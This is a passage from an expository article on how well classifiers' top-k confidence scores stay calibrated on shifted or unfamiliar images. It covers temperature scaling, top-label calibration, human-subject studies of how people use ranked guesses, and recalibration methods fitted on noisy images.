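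Other recalibration methods don't have this property. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, temperature scaling left accuracy unchanged for all 13 networks. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, raised the accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-100 from 33.6% to 36.4% but lowered that of ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 76.2% to 75.9%.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of guesses for each image, but it can change which of two images has the more confident first guess. Suppose the first guess has 50% for both images. For one image, a single other class has the remaining 50%, and for the other, the remaining 999 classes share it equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the first image's top guess stays at 50%, because its two leading logits are equal, while the second's falls to 9%. A temperature that is right for one pattern of lower scores can therefore be far too high for another.

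The same limitation means that one temperature can repair the first percentage and leave the others wrong. Take a classifier with four classes that gives every picture in some group the scores 72%, 18%, 8% and 2%. On shifted images its first guess is right half the time. A temperature of 2 replaces each score with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which brings the first score down to exactly 50%. The table compares the new scores with two invented sets of shifted images. In one, the classifier mostly confuses two similar animals. In the other, blur has removed most of the evidence, so when the first guess is wrong the label could be almost anything:

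| | 1st guess | 2nd guess | 3rd guess | 4th guess | First two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Score at temperature 2 | 50% | 25% | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| True rate, similar animals | 50% | 40% | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| True rate, blur | 50% | 18% | 16% | 16% | 68% |

The ECE of the first guess is now zero on both sets, but the second score is 15 points too low for the similar animals and 7 points too high for the blurred ones. For the similar animals, the total of the first two scores was right before the correction and is now 15 points too low. Any temperature other than 2 would make the first guess's score wrong.

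Temperature scaling usually minimises the log loss, which depends on the score of the true label wherever it appears in the ranking, so the fitted temperature is a compromise between ranks. Even if someone fitted it on the pictures of similar animals themselves, it would be about 1.5, and the scores would be 58%, 23%, 14% and 5%, none of which matches how often the guess at that rank is right.

The ImageNet measurements show the same pattern, but less strongly. Temperature scaling removed 88% of ResNet-152's calibration error at the first guess but only 36% at the second, leaving the second with the larger error. On CIFAR-100 it worked well at both ranks, so the problem isn't inevitable. Gupta and colleagues got lower errors on ImageNet by fitting a separate curve for each rank and another for the first two together. But their procedure doesn't require the corrected first and second scores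 to add up to the corrected total, so a list could show inconsistent percentages.

### Right on average, wrong for the class named

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses a medical example to explain why the lower percentages matter. A system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The 10% could easily decide what the doctor does next, but a test of only the first guess doesn't check it.

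Kumar and colleagues distinguish the calibration error of the first guess from the marginal calibration error, which is averaged over all classes. Methods can rank differently on the two measures. They cite two papers in which temperature scaling was better calibrated than vector scaling on the first guess but worse class by class. Per-class error isn't the same as error at a given rank, but these results show that good calibration on the first guess doesn't necessarily carry over to the other scores.

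Kumar and colleagues also found that wide bins can hide much of the error. For a recalibrated network on ImageNet, the calibration error measured with 15 bins was about 0.02, but the true error was at least twice that. Wide bins are a particular problem for lower-ranked guesses. If the 15 bins have equal widths, the lowest runs from 0% to 6.7%, so a guess scored at 0.1% and one scored at 6% fall into the same bin.

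Even the first guess's percentage may mislead users. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) imagine two equally large groups of patients, one told that they have disease A with probability 0.6 and the other that they have disease B with probability 0.6. The diagnosis is right 20% of the time in the first group and always right in the second. The average accuracy is 60%, so the ordinary ECE is zero, yet the percentage is wrong by 40 points for every patient. A patient told "disease A, 60%" wants to know how often people told the same thing have disease A.

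Gupta and Ramdas call the stricter condition top-label calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy for each predicted class separately. They tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Among predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and accuracy were almost equal, but accuracy was about 20% for one predicted class and about 90% for another. Across several networks, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

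Some of that difference is probably noise. Only about 8% of the 10,000 test images had a confidence below 0.9, so dividing them by bin and by class leaves few in each group, and chance differences count as error. The logical point doesn't depend on those measurements, and it applies equally to the lower guesses. Gupta and Ramdas define a version for lists, in which "husky, 11%" in second place must be right for 11% of the images that have exactly that entry in that place. Their main experiments don't measure this version, only the first guess and the individual classes.

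A more recent method, Top-versus-All, instead reduces calibration to one yes-or-no question, whether the first guess is correct, and fits its correction to the first score alone. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), which introduced the method, argues that many applications need only one confidence value, for example to decide which predictions to reject, and that stricter kinds of calibration are difficult and don't help there. That seems reasonable for those applications, but a top-k list needs more than one confidence value.

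The effect on the lower guesses depends on the correction. Temperature scaling changes all the scores, but only the first guess determines the temperature, as in the four-class example. Histogram binning changes only the first score, which it replaces with the accuracy of predictions with similar confidence on labelled images. The list of 72%, 18%, 8% and 2% would become 50%, 18%, 8% and 2%, which leaves 22% unassigned. If a list began with 52% and 40%, and predictions with 52% confidence were right only 35% of the time, the first guess would drop to 35%, below the second guess at 40%.

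The older alternative is to calibrate each class separately, which covers the whole list. With 25,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, though, each class has only about 25 positive examples. The separate corrections can also change the ranking, and therefore which classes are on the list. The 2024 paper found that this often reduced accuracy.

### Few measurements on shifted images

None of these experiments shows how reliable the second or fifth percentage remains on shifted images. Ovadia and colleagues come closest, since they found similar trends for the top five classes and plotted top-5 error as corruption increases. But a similar overall trend doesn't show which of the five percentages was wrong, or whether their sum matched the inclusion rate.

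Their log loss results do reflect the lower guesses. On the median corrupted version of ImageNet, the loss was 2.91 for the untreated ResNet-50, 2.84 after temperature scaling and 2.45 for the ensemble of ten networks. These losses correspond to typical scores (geometric means) of 5.4%, 5.9% and 8.7% for the true label. The ensemble's advantage therefore isn't limited to a more cautious first percentage. But log loss combines ranking with calibration, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

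Even in 2025 and 2026, there are very few published measurements of rank-r or within-top-k calibration on shifted images. Dong and colleagues compare their method with five earlier ones for covariate shift that all address only the first guess. Their own method also covers individual classes and the full set of scores, but they don't treat rank as a separate case. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) broadly review recalibration methods and propose a new one. They note that many studies model and evaluate only the first guess or the individual classes.

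*Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020) proves that if the full set of scores is calibrated, the score at every rank is calibrated too. But calibration of the full set is very hard to measure. Huang and colleagues point out that common estimates become more biased as the number of classes grows, and that the number of images needed to compensate grows exponentially.

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) attempts such a measurement with a method that doesn't need bins. It compares a ResNet with a vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet pictures made up to 50% darker or brighter. The transformer was better calibrated at every brightness, and the error of both networks hardly changed.

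This is encouraging, but brightness is a mild test. In Zhang and colleagues' results, changing it reduced the Wide ResNet's accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.77 and its top-10 inclusion rate from 0.98 to 0.96. The researchers also expected calibration to stay about the same, and used the brightness changes partly to check whether their measure stayed stable. The result gives little reason to expect similar calibration under frost or glass blur.

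Within-top-k calibration is much easier to measure than calibration of the full set of scores. Anyone with a network's scores on ImageNet-C could add up the five highest for each image, group images with similar totals, and check how often the correct label is among those five. This takes no more images than computing the usual ECE.

### When every guess is wrong

When an image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, the correct label is never among the top k guesses, whatever the value of k. The lower guesses therefore can't offset the first guess's overconfidence by being right more often than their scores suggest. The combined error equals the sum of the scores shown, so it grows with each additional guess. If a photograph of an animal outside the 1,000 classes received the same guesses and scores as the elephant in the Keras example, the first guess would overstate its chance of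 being right by 82.7 percentage points, the first two together by 93.9, and all three by almost 100.

Raising the temperature can bring the first score closer to its accuracy but push the lower scores further from theirs. In the four-class example, it lowered the first score from 72% to 50% but raised the second from 18% to 25% and the third from 8% to 17%. If no class is right, the errors at the second and third ranks have grown, and the total for the first three has fallen only from 98% to 92%. No temperature can bring the total of the k highest of K scores below k/K, so the top five scores from a ten-class network always add up to at least 50%.

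Since these images have no correct label, Ovadia and colleagues reported the distribution of the scores rather than an error. One of their measures was entropy, which depends on the lower guesses as well as the first and is highest when all classes have equal scores. When they showed house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of the methods they compared. More evenly spread scores are a useful warning, but a user who sees five nearly equal percentages may still assume that one of the five names is right.

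In everyday use, a classifier is likely to receive some pictures that belong to none of its classes. Suppose these make up 20% of the pictures and the rest are as hard to classify as the frosted ones in Zhang and colleagues' test. The top-10 list would then contain the right label for 56% of all pictures. Even a list of all 1,000 classes would contain it for only 80%, although its scores would always add up to 100%.

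## What do people do with the list when the image is unfamiliar?

The harm a poor list does depends partly on the person reading it. A user who recognizes a horse in a blurred photograph can ignore ten wrong guesses, and the right name in seventh place may still help someone who can't make out the picture. The most direct evidence comes from an online experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used the Wide ResNet whose inclusion rates they had measured on corrupted images.

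### Four displays, sixteen pictures

They recruited 600 adults in the United States and paid them $4 each, plus 25 cents for every correct label. Each participant labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, four of them clean and twelve with severe blur, snow or frost. Participants could choose any of the 1,000 classes by typing a name or searching a tree of categories, and could look at a sample photograph of each class.

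The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to each of four displays. The first group saw no predictions, the second saw the classifier's top prediction with its softmax score, and the third saw the top ten predictions with their scores. The fourth saw a prediction set, a list whose length varies by image, with the labels ordered by score but no scores shown.

The pictures came from a pool of 80, half of them clean and half corrupted. Zhang and colleagues called a picture easy or hard according to how well the classifier had done on it, then split each group by whether the picture's prediction set was relatively small or large. This gave eight groups of ten pictures. The table shows how often participants chose the right label for the corrupted ones. The figures in brackets show how often the display contained that label:

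| Corrupted pictures | Average set size | No help | First guess | Ten guesses | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.0 and 28.1 | about 38% | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 23.6% | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 52.2% | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

(The 38% isn't in the paper, but it follows from the average for all corrupted pictures.)

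On the easy pictures, the first guess was always right, and seeing it more than doubled people's accuracy. On the hard pictures with smaller sets, the first guess was always wrong, so people who saw it had to reject it to answer correctly. They were right 16.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% for people who saw no guess. Seeing the guess probably did some harm, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the 95% intervals for the two figures overlap slightly.

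The list of ten did the clearest harm. It reduced accuracy from 52.2% to 30.1% on the hard pictures with larger sets, and here the intervals are far apart. The list contained the right label for only two of the ten pictures. A single guess was right for one of the ten, yet it reduced accuracy less. Perhaps people easily dismiss one wrong name, but assume when they see ten that the answer must be among them. About 60% of the people who saw one guess used the category tree to find a better match, compared with about 23% of those who saw ten.

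But on the other hard pictures, the same kind of list raised people's accuracy from 23.6% to 36.3%. The list contained the correct label for six out of ten of these pictures, and people rarely recognised the object without help. A list of ten seems to help when users can't recognise the object themselves and the correct label is likely to be listed, but it seems to hurt when they would have recognised the object anyway.

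"Hard" here means hard for the classifier. People without help were right about 38% of the time on the easy corrupted pictures and averaged about the same on the hard ones. They did much better on the hard pictures that had larger sets than on those with smaller sets, which may just reflect which ten pictures ended up in each group. The statistical model behind the intervals accounts for differences between participants but not between individual pictures, so a different selection of pictures could change the results more than the intervals suggest.

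The benefit was also much larger than the harm. Showing the first guess added about 51 percentage points on the easy corrupted pictures and subtracted about 9 on the hard ones. If these pictures were typical, a single guess would help on balance unless more than about 85% of the images were hard. But a user looking at one frosted photograph can't tell whether it is easy or hard, so they can't tell whether the guess is likely to help.

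### Is it enough for the label to be on the list?

Prediction sets contained the correct label for 90% of the hard corrupted pictures, but participants chose it only about half the time. They also missed correct labels on shorter lists. When participants answered wrong on hard clean pictures, the correct label had been on the list of ten 80% of the time and in the prediction set 60% of the time.

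The length of the sets may explain some of this. On the hard clean pictures, people who saw prediction sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8.0 names and 52.8% when they averaged 51.5. (The paper's text gives these averages as 2.6 and 19.5, but its table shows that those belong to the easy pictures.) But the pictures with longer sets were also harder for the classifier, so length doesn't explain the whole difference.

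On hard corrupted pictures, the prediction sets had an advantage because they contained the right label more often than the list of ten. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) removed that advantage by comparing prediction sets with fixed-length lists that contained the right label equally often. One of its three tasks used ObjectNet, the collection of familiar objects in unusual settings. Fixed-length lists mostly improved people's accuracy compared with no help, and prediction sets improved it further in all three tasks, with medium-sized effects. The paper attributes the difference to the sets being shorter on average and to their length indicating how uncertain the model is.

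*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A calibrated list of percentages shows how likely each name is, so someone who knows how bad each possible mistake would be can calculate the best choice. A prediction set of 30 names doesn't show how likely each one is.

A wrong guess can also help, because a user who rejects "husky" may still look among the dogs. Zhang and colleagues counted the steps in the category tree between each answer and the true label. On hard clean pictures with smaller sets, the average distance was 2.4 steps for people without help and 1.8 for those who saw the first guess, although the two groups were right about equally often.

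### People kept choosing from the list

For the four clean pictures, 95% of the people who saw ten guesses took all their answers from the list. For the twelve corrupted ones, only 25% did. That looks like a sharp fall in reliance, but it is harder to choose from the list twelve times in a row than four times. If everyone had the same chance of doing so on each picture, the figures would correspond to these rates per picture:

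| Display | Answers taken from it, clean | Answers taken from it, corrupted | Display contained the label, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 79% | 75% | 52% |
| Ten guesses | 99% | 89% | 70% |
| Prediction set | 97% | 94% | 95% |

These estimates are rough because people differ in how much they rely on such help, but they suggest that participants adjusted far too little. When shown ten guesses, participants took nearly nine in ten of their answers from the list, even though it contained the right label only seven times in ten.

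Most participants described using the predictions as one source of evidence. Some looked at them first and checked them against the picture, while others formed their own idea first and then looked for a match. Only about 1% to 3% of those who saw predictions said they relied entirely on their own judgement because the predictions were inaccurate or useless. A few of those who saw scores said they trusted high ones more, such as those above 50%.

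People also overestimated what the displays were worth. At the end of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to have the same display for another 16 pictures. On average, participants would pay $1.84 for ten guesses, $1.78 for prediction sets and $1.70 for the first guess. Compared with no help, these displays had increased the average bonus by only $0.88, $0.98 and $0.86, respectively.

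Even so, the help raised people's average accuracy across all the corrupted pictures, from 38% without it to 59% with one guess or ten and 63% with prediction sets. The classifier's first guess was right 52% of the time, so people and classifier together did better than either did alone. But the researchers had chosen equal numbers of easy and hard pictures. Under frost, zoom blur or glass blur, the classifier's first guess is right less than half the time, so the average benefit there would probably be smaller.

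### Did poor calibration cause the mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues say the top-k scores were well calibrated on the easy corrupted pictures, and they think model misspecification made them poorly calibrated on the hard ones. Their definition of "hard" makes this explanation difficult to test.

A picture counted as hard if the classifier's log loss on it was above 0.72, meaning the true label scored below exp(−0.72), or about 0.49. A label that scores above 0.5 is always the first guess, so the classifier's first guess was right for almost all the easy pictures, and nearly all of its errors were on hard ones.

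Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would look badly calibrated after such a selection. Suppose it gives 100 pictures the same list, "husky 60%, wolf 40%", and 60 of them do show huskies. The log loss is 0.51 for each husky and 0.92 for each wolf, so the huskies count as easy and the wolves as hard:

| Pictures | Number | Score of the first guess | Accuracy of the first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
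| All | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Easy | 60 | 60% | 100% |
| Hard | 40 | 60% | 0% |

The classifier appears underconfident by 40 points on the easy pictures and overconfident by 60 on the hard ones, though none of its percentages is wrong. Dividing pictures into easy and hard requires the correct label, which someone looking at the picture doesn't have. Sorting them by the first guess's score or by the size of the prediction set would avoid the problem, since both are known before anyone sees the label.

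The experiment shows the same pattern. The first guess was right for all the easy pictures, 40% to 50% of the hard clean ones and 0% to 10% of the hard corrupted ones. Corruption lowered accuracy on the hard pictures, but if the confidence scores fell by the same amount, calibration didn't change. Zhang and colleagues don't report calibration error for the corrupted images, so we don't know whether it did.

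The direction of any error is also uncertain. They used the newer of two sets of weights that the software library PyTorch provides for this network, IMAGENET1K_V2. The training recipe for these weights includes label smoothing, which trains the network to give even the correct class slightly less than 100%. It also includes CutMix and a related technique, mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that both mixup and label smoothing reduce overconfidence. That paper didn't test these weights, but they may well be underconfident on clean pictures, as ConvNeXt is. If so, the corruption may have offset part of the error.

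The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of wrong percentages. That would require showing different groups the same names with different percentages, but no two groups differed in this way, and the group with prediction sets saw no percentages at all. The researchers assigned the displays at random, so the differences in accuracy between groups are good evidence of what these displays did on these pictures. But those differences show the effect of wrong or missing names, which even a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing prediction sets with recalibrated top-k scores in future work.

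### The same advice with a different percentage

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with photographs of cities. Each of 126 participants chose one of three possible locations, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%:

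| Average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) | Participants who noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

Confidence scores that were ten points too high or too low removed around 40% of the benefit of the advice. People adopted more wrong suggestions when confidence was too high and rejected more correct ones when it was too low. In both cases, most thought the percentages were about right. The ten-point error is about as large as the untreated ResNet-50's on the median corrupted version of ImageNet, though the pictures people saw weren't unfamiliar in the way ImageNet-C's are.

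Warning people about the AI's miscalibration did not significantly improve results in a second experiment by Li and colleagues, with another 126 people. Participants were told whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. During practice, they also saw whether each answer was right and a summary of the AI's overall performance. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but participants also trusted the suggestions less, although these were as accurate as before. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4. People followed fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more good ones.

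A general notice that "percentages may be too high for unusual photographs" could have the same effect. To use the notice well, a reader would have to lower the percentage but still treat the name beside it as useful evidence.

### Learning to correct the percentages

People can learn this kind of correction through practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds of a task in which an AI named the colour with the most dots in a short animation and stated its confidence. Participants had to judge whether the AI was right, and immediately learned the answer. In fact the numbers of dots were equal, so the percentage was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its scores were standard, too high, too low or reversed, so that a high score meant it was probably wrong. The table shows how often participants judged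 the AI correctly:

| AI's scores | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with scores that were too high or too low as with standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder. With these, 44% of participants failed to meet the researchers' criterion for learning, which was more than 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions.

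Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that a person reads into it, then

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its scores. With b = 0 and w = 1, the person takes every percentage at face value. With w = 0, the percentage doesn't affect their trust, and with a negative w, higher scores reduce it.

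The researchers estimated that people began with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69, though w varied widely. Someone with these values would read 90% as 89%, but 50% as 65% and 20% as 41%. If users of top-k lists read scores in a similar way, a low percentage on a strange photograph would warn them less than it should. But the study's task was very different and involved only one score at a time.

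After each round, the model compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. For the person above, with an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both numbers, the difference is −0.89 if the AI gives 90% confidence and is wrong. Trust falls from 0.60 to 0.44 and sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34. The person now reads 90% as about 76%. One confident mistake therefore has a large effect, but only if the person learns that the AI was wrong.

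That condition often fails outside the laboratory. Someone who photographs an unfamiliar beetle may never learn its name from anyone else. The experiment also made learning unusually easy, since an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its scores alone. The relation between scores and accuracy stayed the same for all 50 rounds, whereas with a real classifier it can change from one photograph to the next. In the experiment, the best cut-off for believing the AI was 50% with standard scores and 75% with scores that were too high. A user who has learned a 50% cut-off on clear photographs would need to notice when a photograph is foggy and switch to a stricter cut-off.

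Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This is a sensible way to catch a bad model, but it doesn't test the model on images the person can't identify. Someone who tries an app on a rose, a daisy and the family dog may find it right every time, and then trust it on a plant it was never trained to recognise.

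### Do people notice that the case is unfamiliar?

Frost or blur is visible, so a user could suspect that the classifier will struggle, but unfamiliar inputs often look normal. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) studied such inputs using text and tables instead of images. Two tasks involved predicting from a short profile whether a defendant would break the terms of release or reoffend. The models were trained only on defendants above a cut-off age of 25 or 26, so younger defendants were out of distribution. In the third task, the model predicted a person's profession from a short biography, and biographies shorter than those in its training data were out of distribution.

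Before looking at the effect of AI help, they compared the accuracy of people and models working separately:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

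Each task had 1,296 participants, divided among six forms of help. People with help did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but they still didn't reliably beat the model. The gap narrowed partly because the model got worse, so Liu and colleagues also looked at how often people agreed with its wrong predictions. For defendants, this happened less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. For biographies it didn't, and people generally agreed with the model more on the unfamiliar ones.

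On Zhang and colleagues' corrupted pictures, people and the classifier did better together than separately. The result probably differs from Liu and colleagues' because people know what dogs and teapots look like, while few can predict who will reoffend. For most users, identifying a rare mushroom or a rash is probably closer to predicting reoffending, even though it starts with a photograph. Liu and colleagues also showed no confidence scores, so their participants had to detect the model's mistakes from the case itself and the words or facts the display highlighted.

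Researchers have less often studied images of unknown classes, for which every name on the list is wrong. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people to supervise a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Each screen showed 15 pictures, five of them wrongly labelled, for 18 seconds. Participants could change any label to "cat", "dog" or "other". For half the participants, the errors were cats labelled as dogs and dogs labelled as cats. For the rest, the errors were squirrels and other small mammals labelled as cats or dogs.

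In both conditions, a yellow border marked every error as a low-confidence decision. The researchers expected people to do better with the squirrels because the mistakes would be easier to understand. With the squirrels, participants reported a better understanding of how the model worked and corrected errors faster, but they corrected fewer of them. Their willingness to rely on the model didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

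This test was favourable to the participants. They knew the model could recognise only cats and dogs, they had an "other" option, and every mistake came with a warning. A top-k list usually has no "other" option or warnings, and the user may not know which classes the model was trained on.

The low-confidence marks probably still helped. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, another group of 130 people sorted pictures with one of two models. One gave high confidence scores whether or not it was right, and the other's scores matched its accuracy better. People performed better with the second model and became more willing to rely on it over time. Harris and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which inexperienced users did worst with a model that was often wrong but always confident, and rated it the least trustworthy. Users can therefore come to distrust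 such a model without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

A confidence score that responds to unfamiliar inputs can change how willing people are to act on a prediction. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested health models with a confidence score based on how much an input differed from the training data. In an online study, people trusted results with a high score and were more willing to act on them, while a low score made them more cautious. This is useful if the score falls on unfamiliar inputs. If an ordinary softmax score stays high on a picture of a skin condition that was not in the training data, the same trust would make people too willing to act on the result.

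### Lists in everyday apps

Consumer apps show ranked guesses in different ways. The plant app Pl@ntNet has displayed a percentage beside each candidate species, while iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife, has ranked its suggestions without percentages. A skin-condition tool that Google announced in 2021 asked users for three photographs and information about their symptoms, then returned a list of possible matches from 288 conditions.

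Leaving out the percentages avoids false precision, but users can still see from the order which name the program scored highest, and a short list still suggests that the answer is on it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, half of the people who said they trusted the prediction sets mentioned focusing on the names at the top, although they saw no scores.

Mushroom apps show how inaccurate such tools can be. In 2023, Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues tested three of them on photographs of 78 specimens from the Australian state of Victoria. The best app identified 49% correctly, and the other two 35% each. These figures don't measure calibration or show how many of the mushrooms were unfamiliar to the apps. But users need a good idea of when to doubt an app that names the wrong mushroom about half the time. Many can't judge the answer themselves, and few will have had 50 rounds of practice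 with immediate feedback.

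## Can the percentages be recalibrated for unfamiliar images?

Users seldom get enough feedback to learn how much to trust a percentage, so developers try to correct the percentages before users see them. The standard correction, temperature scaling, works well on familiar images but often fails on unfamiliar ones. Researchers have adapted it in many ways, and some of these versions help, but they usually work less well on familiar images.

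### One number for every image

Temperature scaling starts after training has finished. A developer runs the network on labelled images that it hasn't trained on and records the logits. With K classes, the formula for the corrected scores is

score(c) = exp(z_c / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

The temperature T is the only number left to choose. The developer picks the value that gives the lowest log loss on those labelled images and then uses it for every later image. The network's parameters don't change. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, and one below 1 spreads them out.

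Guo and colleagues fitted the temperature for ImageNet networks on 25,000 images and tested it on another 25,000. The ECE of ResNet-152 fell from 0.055 to 0.019. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet fell from 0.165 to 0.013. They also tried matrix scaling, which overfits much more easily because it replaces the single temperature with a table of weights, about a million for 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-100 it raised the same network's ECE to 0.255, and on ImageNet the fitting did not converge.

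The best T is also easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, with exactly one lowest point if the network gets at least one fitting image wrong. If the network gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes the confidence in every first guess toward 100%. To guard against this when there are few fitting images, they suggest not letting T go below 1. But that would also rule out the right correction for an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt.

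When the log loss on the fitting images is at its minimum, it equals the loss expected if the corrected scores were the true probabilities. This equality is an average over the fitting images, so it may not hold for another set of images. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, fitting and test images all come from the same distribution.

### Clear and foggy photographs

An invented network with two classes shows what happens otherwise. On every clear photograph its top logit is 4 higher than the other, and it is right 90% of the time. On every foggy photograph the lead is 3, and it is right 60% of the time. With two classes, the confidence is 1 / [1 + exp(−lead/T)], which gives:

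| Images used for fitting | Temperature | Confidence on clear photographs (90% right) | Confidence on foggy photographs (60% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Clear | 1.8 | 90% | 84% |
| Foggy | 7.4 | 63% | 60% |
| Equal numbers of both | 2.9 | 80% | 74% |

The temperature fitted on clear photographs leaves the network overconfident by 24 points on foggy ones, and the temperature fitted on foggy photographs makes it underconfident by 27 points on clear ones. Fitting on both kinds gives a temperature between the two, which leaves the network miscalibrated on each.

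No other temperature would suit both groups either, because dividing both leads by the same number keeps their ratio at 4 to 3. Confidences of 90% and 60% require leads of 2.20 and 0.41, a ratio of more than 5 to 1. If the network had classified 84% of the foggy photographs correctly, a temperature of 1.8 would have suited both groups. So a temperature fitted on familiar images works on unfamiliar ones only if accuracy falls as far as the smaller lead implies.

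### Fitting on harder images

If the new images will be harder, one could make the fitting images harder too. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, added random noise to the labelled images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps to the level of guessing. They then fitted several corrections on the noisy images and tested them on other kinds of corruption. One was isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase from scores to observed accuracy, so it can change high and low scores by different amounts. The table gives the average ECE for five of their seven ImageNet networks:

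| Network | Untreated | Temperature, clean images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic regression, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| VGG-19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.029 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.049 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.046 |

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images left EfficientNet and MobileNet worse calibrated than no correction, and Hekler and colleagues later found much the same for newer networks. Fitting on noisy images instead gave a better temperature for five of the seven networks, but a slightly worse one for ResNet-50 and a much worse one for VGG-19.

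Some of the test corruptions, such as speckle noise, resembled the noise in the fitting images, which may make the method look better than it is. But fitting on noisy images also improved every correction for ResNet-50 on the real photographs in ObjectNet. On the ObjectNet classes that aren't in ImageNet, it lowered the confidence scores, as it should, because every guess there is wrong.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble*, found that fitting ResNet-152's temperature on noisy images raised its ECE on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 0.020 to 0.058. They attribute the increase to the share of fitting images that the model misclassifies. A confident wrong answer adds far more to the log loss than a right one, so the temperature that minimizes the loss is higher when the set contains more errors. When they resampled the fitting images to change the share of errors,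 calibration on ordinary pictures was generally best if it stayed near its original level.

Their own method therefore fits two temperatures. The first uses the ordinary fitting set, and the second uses a set with ten wrong predictions for every right one. It then blends them for each new collection:

1/T = α / T_easy + (1 − α) / T_hard

Here α is the network's average confidence on the new images divided by its average confidence on the ordinary fitting set. If confidence hasn't fallen, α is 1 and the ordinary temperature applies. This requires no labels for the new images, and batches of 64 were enough to estimate α. For ResNet-152, the ECE was:

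| Test images | Untreated | Temperature scaling | Blended temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (one of three versions) | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Sketches | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.104 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.179 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.509 | 0.426 | 0.381 |

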